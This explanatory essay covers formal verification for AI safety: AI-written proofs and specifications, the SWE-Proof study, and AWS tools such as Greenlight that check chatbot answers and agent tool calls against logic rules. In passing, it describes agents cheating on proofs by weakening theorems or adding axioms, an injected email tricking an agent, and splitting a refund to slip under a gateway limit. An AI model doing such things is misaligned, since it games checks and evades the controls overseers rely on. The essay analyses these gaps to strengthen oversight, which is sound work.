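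Mathematics is the clearest case. In 2026 Anthropic published a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI agents had written in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries, so the agents didn't have to invent a specification or model the physical world.

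Even with a fixed statement, people have to check what an AI has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Ganguly and colleagues list ways an agent can cheat, such as weakening the theorem or adding a convenient axiom. EasyProver prevents this by freezing the statement and allowing only approved axioms. These precautions protect an existing specification but cannot show that it is the right one.

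### Specifications have not kept pace

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a study by AWS and several universities, provides the best evidence on writing specifications. It used a program called BenchProofer to produce a formal specification, an implementation and a proof for each of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) describes the program as an open-source tool for turning existing test suites into verification tasks.

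One bug report describes a plotting program that cuts off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and each side of the box to touch a point. The reporter never mentioned the second condition, but without it a box that is far too large would satisfy the specification.

Ma and colleagues gave the 500 tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Working alone, it produced patches that passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. When it also had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, the pass rate was between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification tool. With a correct specification supplied, the rate rose to about 95%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification added 6.9 percentage points beyond that.

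In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote passed an audit. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was that they covered too little of what the report asked for. They seldom misdescribed the functions they did cover. This pattern is worrying for AI safety because a proof against an incomplete specification is still valid and gives no sign that anything is missing.

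The study is limited because its auditors were language models, and newer models may write better specifications. The supplied specifications also had an advantage, because the agent that wrote them could see the correct patch. BenchProofer's success therefore shows that AI can write good specifications when a known solution exists to check them against, but no one has such a solution for a requirement like "no human is harmed". Ma and colleagues add that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches an intention stated in ordinary language.

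Fast provers help with specification because they can expose mistakes. If an author expects a property to follow from a specification and the prover refutes it, something is wrong with the specification or the expectation. Ganguly and colleagues use such refutations to check their generated statements. An author with fast provers could test hundreds of expected consequences in an afternoon, so it is too strong to conclude that faster proving does nothing to ease the specification bottleneck. However, this method finds errors only in properties that somebody thought to state, and omissions were the main problem in the SWE-Proof study.

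### Choosing targets that can be specified

Proponents can also reply that engineers should start with systems whose requirements they can write down. ARIA has moved in this direction. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA shifted £18 million from training AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. She says this was because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and does not cite difficulty with specification.

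The thesis nevertheless treats specification as a central problem. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people must audit those carefully. ARIA is funding ways to help people state their requirements, find hidden assumptions and settle disagreements about acceptable risk. For scientific models of epidemics or the economy, for example, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to the much weaker goal of checking that it is consistent.

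Cybersecurity is a promising place to begin. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. According to Donaldson, ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects invites teams to build security-critical components that are ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their key properties. Its slogan, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", reflects the argument that anyone can check a proof without trusting its source. Donaldson agrees but adds that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

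His own project under this call, Keystone, is a good example of a well-chosen target. Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, aim to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software uses elaborate shortcuts to save time and memory, and a mistake could expose one user's queries to another. Donaldson likes the target because it has what he calls a "clean specification", meaning that the next token, or piece of text, is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding tokens. The team wants to prove that the fast software computes that function. Someone will probably still have to decide how much rounding error to allow, and keeping users apart needs its own specification, but engineers know how to settle these questions.

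If Keystone succeeds, people will have good reason to believe that a server runs a model faithfully, but they will learn nothing about whether the model's output is safe. A server that runs the model correctly will still deliver dangerous advice if the weights produce it.

Choosing targets that can be specified answers the claim that formal verification has little to offer AI safety, but it mostly means accepting that nobody can yet specify the harms that made guaranteed safe AI attractive. Secure software would make it harder for an AI to steal data, copy itself or attack infrastructure. But Omohundro's list of what needs protection also includes social mechanisms that a manipulative AI could exploit, and the specification objection still applies to those.

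Ammann still hopes to extend ARIA's work to harder targets in energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. A verified controller for a working electricity grid would test the objection much more directly than verified software does, because the controller's world model would have to cover weather, ageing equipment and the people who use the power.

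## Turning written rules into logic for language models and agents

Companies have many rules, written in ordinary language, about refunds, loans, travel and customer data. Such rules are harder to formalize than "this storage bucket is not public" but much easier than "no human is harmed". AWS sells tools that translate these company rules into logic, then check what a chatbot tells a customer or what an AI agent tries to do against them. AWS's engineers mostly wrote the specifications for its earlier work themselves, but each customer of these tools needs a new one and usually has nobody who knows formal logic.

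### Checking a chatbot's answers

The chatbot service, Automated Reasoning checks, is part of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for building on language models. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains it with a park's admission policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can cover up to half the price with credits, which come in packs of five and cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor actually spends.

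Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and a chatbot says no. The service checks the answer as follows:

1. Beforehand, a language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and rules, such as "if it is low season, the fee is 0.75 times the base fee". The software then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing.
2. People can review the rules, in logic or in simple English sentences built from templates. The software warns them about contradictions and unused variables, and they can write test questions or have a solver generate them.
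3. When the chatbot answers, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise $P$ (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a conclusion $C$ (no entry).
4. An SMT solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default all three must agree.
5. The solver compares the claim with the policy's rules, $M$, and returns a verdict.

The answer is "valid" if $M$ and $P$ together imply $C$, and "invalid" if they imply that $C$ is false. If they imply neither, the answer is "satisfiable", meaning it could be right or wrong depending on unstated facts. A premise that contradicts the rules is "impossible". The service can also report that the translations disagree or that it could not translate the text.

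The chatbot's "no" is only satisfiable. Without credits, the visit costs $(0.6 \times 37.50 + 10) \times 1.1 = 35.75$ dollars, which is 35 cents too much. But the visitor can buy $15 of credits for $9. The price before tax is then $0.75 \times 37.50 + 10 = 38.125$ dollars, and the credits reduce the cash due to $23.125. Adding the $9 spent on credits gives $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so the visitor can get in. An and colleagues report that two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. Newer models may well get it right, but the solver also supplies a counterexample that anyone can check with a calculator.

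### What "up to 99%" measures

Cook told All Things Distributed that the service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". The figure most likely refers to what An and colleagues call soundness, the share of all decisions in which the service does *not* approve a wrong answer. They tested it on 563 questions and answers, three times each, which made 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them:

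$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\%$$

A service that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report how often the service approved correct answers. In 1,131 decisions about correct answers, it approved the answer 169 times and failed to do so 962 times (85%). Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong.

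For comparison, the researchers had three language models judge the answers without logic, and counted an answer as approved only if all three agreed. These judges wrongly approved 30 answers and correctly approved 366, so 7.6% of their approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% for AWS's service. The logic made each approval somewhat more reliable, but most of the advantage in soundness came from approving fewer answers.

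The service can still be useful despite its low recall. A bank may prefer to send many correct answers to a human rather than promise one customer an interest rate it doesn't offer. The chatbot can also use the solver's counterexample to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, although the same service gave the feedback and approved the answers. In *Prove It, Part 2*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) advertise "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA" (quality assurance). The software can examine every answer, but someone still has to deal with those it doesn't approve.

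A correctly working solver marks a claim valid only if it follows from the rules, so the wrong approvals probably came from errors in translating the policy or the answer into logic.

### Does the formula mean what the sentence means?

Nobody had reviewed the rules used in that test. An and colleagues studied the effect of review separately, on Ryanair's refund policy. Several person-hours of work reduced wrong approvals from two to none on 62 test cases and raised the share of correct answers that were confirmed from 25% to 45.5%. The results are encouraging, but the sample is small and only about a third of the cases were held back from the reviewers.

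Some of the problems they found came from the policy's wording, not from logic. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether that includes passengers who then took the flight, and only the airline can settle that.

The translation caused another problem. The policy begins by denying refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later. The language model turned the opening sentence into a rule with no exceptions and added a second rule that passengers who are denied boarding get a refund. Together, these rules imply that no one can be denied boarding on a flight that operates. The service marked a question about a passenger denied boarding on such a flight as "impossible" and identified the two rules responsible, so the reviewers could fix them.

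Solvers are good at exposing contradictions like this, but a formula that is consistent but wrong is much harder to catch. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes checking a formula's grammar as routine but checking its meaning as "an open challenge". Comparing several translations helps. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses this method to find ambiguity. If a requirement yields several formulas and a solver shows they are not equivalent, its wording probably needs attention. The paper also describes translating formulas into English and back to see whether the meaning has changed. However, comparing translations won't reveal an error if the models all misread a sentence in the same way.

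Careful human review would catch some of these shared mistakes, but it gets harder as documents grow. When An and colleagues ran the translation on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, and few people could read that many rules and notice that one was missing.

### From answers to actions

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on other systems through tool calls, such as a request to pay a refund. But tool calls are easier to check than sentences because they have named fields with definite values. Software can compare a refund amount with a limit without using a language model to interpret the request. Only the company's rules then have to be translated into logic, whereas checking a chatbot also requires translating its answer, which can introduce another error.

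AWS's simplest tool for this is AgentCore Policy, which checks one tool call at a time. AWS says that AgentCore Policy intercepts traffic through an agent's gateway and evaluates each request against rules in Cedar, AWS's verified language for access rules, before the request reaches a tool. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes an AWS claim that no one else seems to offer this type of guarantee. The guarantee covers the policy language, so customers still have to write the right policies.

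Many rules depend on what happened earlier. An agent might be allowed to read medical records and to send email, but not to send email after reading the records. AWS's open-source language Dogwood covers such cases with temporal logic, which adds operators for "always", "before" and "after" to ordinary logic. Its rules can require an approval, limit total spending, or restrict an agent once it has seen sensitive information. In Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*, Cook also discusses using temporal logic to specify how agents should behave.

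On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which helps customers write rules and enforces them. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how an agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the customer's team decides which connections to allow. A language model drafts rules from procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A solver looks for conflicts between rules and for paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before approving a new rule, the team can see which past calls it would have blocked. Greenlight then enforces the approved rules at the gateway or in a sandbox, outside the agent, which cannot change them.

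Denying access by default protects against one common omission, because a tool that everyone forgot about stays blocked. It doesn't help when someone allows a tool but forgets a condition on its use. Rules drafted from logs of past behaviour may also carry over bad habits that nobody has noticed.

### One refund rule

Take the rule "no refund above $500 without prior approval". Let $\text{refund}(o,x)$ mean that the agent refunds $x$ dollars on order $o$, and let $\text{approved}(o,x)$ mean that a manager approves that refund. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every step" and $\mathbf{O}$ for "at some earlier step", the rule reads:

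$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[\,(\text{refund}(o,x) \wedge x > 500) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(o,x)\,\big]$$

A tool that checks only the current call can read the amount but can't determine whether an approval came first, unless other software adds that fact to the request. Tracking the sequence of events lets a tool enforce the whole rule.

A proof would establish that the gateway never allows a refund above $500 without an earlier approval on record. It would cover every sequence of calls the agent might make, including sequences that no tester would try. It would hold even if a malicious email had tricked the agent into attempting such a refund, because the gateway does not rely on the agent's cooperation.

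But an agent could still refund $900 on one order in three payments of $300, since each payment is below the limit. The company could close this gap by applying the limit to the total refunded on an order. The solver would not suggest that change unless someone stated that splitting a refund is forbidden.

The proof also assumes that the approval tool works as its name suggests. Suppose it returns "approved" as soon as it puts the request in a manager's queue. The record then contains an approval, and the gateway allows the payment even though no manager has looked at it. With the split refund, the specification didn't capture what the company wanted. With the faulty tool, the problem is that the formal model misdescribes what the tool does. A third problem would arise if the agent could reach the payment system through another gateway that nobody had checked.

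### A thousand steps

Companies that worry about such mistakes usually have people review an agent's important decisions. Many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for Greenlight by saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps gives a success rate of about 35% (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The figure is closer to 37% ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$) if errors are independent and a single one ruins the task.

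The calculation is a good argument that being usually right is not enough reason to trust an agent. But Greenlight prevents only the errors that break a written rule. If the agent refunds $40 to the wrong customer, it has obeyed the refund rule and still failed. Blocking a bad call also does not complete the task, so Greenlight should raise the chance of avoiding certain harms more than the chance of success.

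Garman also said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That claim is reasonable for the gateway, which applies a formula the same way every time, but too strong for the language model that drafts the formula from a company's documents.

### Greenlight and the gatekeeper

Greenlight's design is similar enough to compare with Dalrymple's gatekeeper, the checked component that would let an AI's action through only if it meets a safety specification. AWS does not present Greenlight as a version of the gatekeeper, so the comparison below is an inference from descriptions of the two designs.

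| Component | Gatekeeper | Greenlight |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid | The agent's tools, its permissions and what the tools report |
| Specification | An upper limit on the probability of harm | Rules about which tool calls are allowed, and when |
| Authors | Human experts with AI help; people audit every change | A language model drafts; the customer's team approves |
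| Verifier | A search for a proof, then a formally verified proof checker | A solver that examines the rules, then a check on each call |
| If a check fails | A backup controller brings the system to a safe state | The gateway blocks the call |

Both designs leave the neural network unverified and put the check where the AI cannot alter it. Greenlight is therefore an early example of the enforcement that Dalrymple had in mind.

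Greenlight and the gatekeeper differ most in their world models. A gatekeeper for a power grid would need to predict what happens to the grid after each action, whereas Greenlight's analysis largely ends at the tool call. For example, it can determine whether an agent may send an email, but it can't predict what the reader will do as a result. This narrower scope makes Greenlight far easier to build but excludes most of the harms that motivated the gatekeeper.

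The lack of a backup controller could matter even in ordinary business. An agent could cancel a passenger's flight and then find that a rule forbids it to book the replacement. The passenger would be stranded even though the rules permitted every call that went through. An AWS customer could write a rule against cancelling before a replacement is booked, but only if someone thought of it. Dalrymple's design would require the system to confirm before each step that it could still recover.

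### What the analysts say

The industry analyst Frank Dickson (not Andrew Dickson, the critic of guaranteed safe AI) assesses Greenlight mostly favourably in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report. He points out that AgentCore Policy already enforced rules outside the agent, and that Microsoft released an open-source toolkit with a similar role in April. He thinks Greenlight adds a check of the rules themselves before they take effect. The solver searches the possible sequences of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and it looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, also reports that Greenlight looks for risky combinations of access. Checking combinations seems an advance over reading rules one at a time, because people are bad at imagining them.

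Dickson's main reservation is that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Many companies' actual policy is scattered across folders, the memories of a few long-serving employees, and unrecorded exceptions. Millward quotes Garman telling AWS's partner firms that customers "need your help" and asking them to contribute their knowledge of each customer's business, which fits Dickson's concern.

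Dickson praises AWS for documenting the assumptions behind each kind of result. Several are easy to overlook:

- The analysis takes a tool's report of what it did as true, so an identity check that wrongly returns "verified" lies outside the proof.
- Greenlight does not know who counts as a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling.
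- A check of permissions applies to the gateway the customer names and does not show that the agent cannot reach a different one.
- Some questions have no conclusive answer.

In the refund example, the spelling problem could arise if a rule covered payments marked "USD" and a tool also accepted "usd". Because of these limits, which are not flaws in the logic, a customer has to read the conditions attached to a "verified" result as carefully as the result itself. Dickson recommends treating the limits as a checklist, running new rules at first in a mode that only logs violations, and keeping a person involved in any action that cannot be undone.

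Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Infotech quoted in the same report, is more concerned with the people who must write the rules. The security, legal, communications and finance departments all have to agree on them. Finance can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a human to interpret it. A company can replace that instruction with a precise rule, such as a limit on the compensation an agent may offer, but the rule will permit some bad judgements and forbid some good ones.

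### How far Cook and Fisher think proof can reach

Cook is enthusiastic about these tools, but he told IT Brew (2026) that "it's still humans making decisions about what should be true and not true". This is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's view that people should keep control of the specification, although Cook was talking about tools for checking AI output, not controlling AGI.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Cook and Kathleen Fisher of the research organisation RAND explain that a security guarantee depends on assumptions and specifications as well as proofs. They discuss using formal methods to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, to train models that write code, and to support a "great software rewrite". Each of these uses requires people to specify what software should do, but not to define harm.
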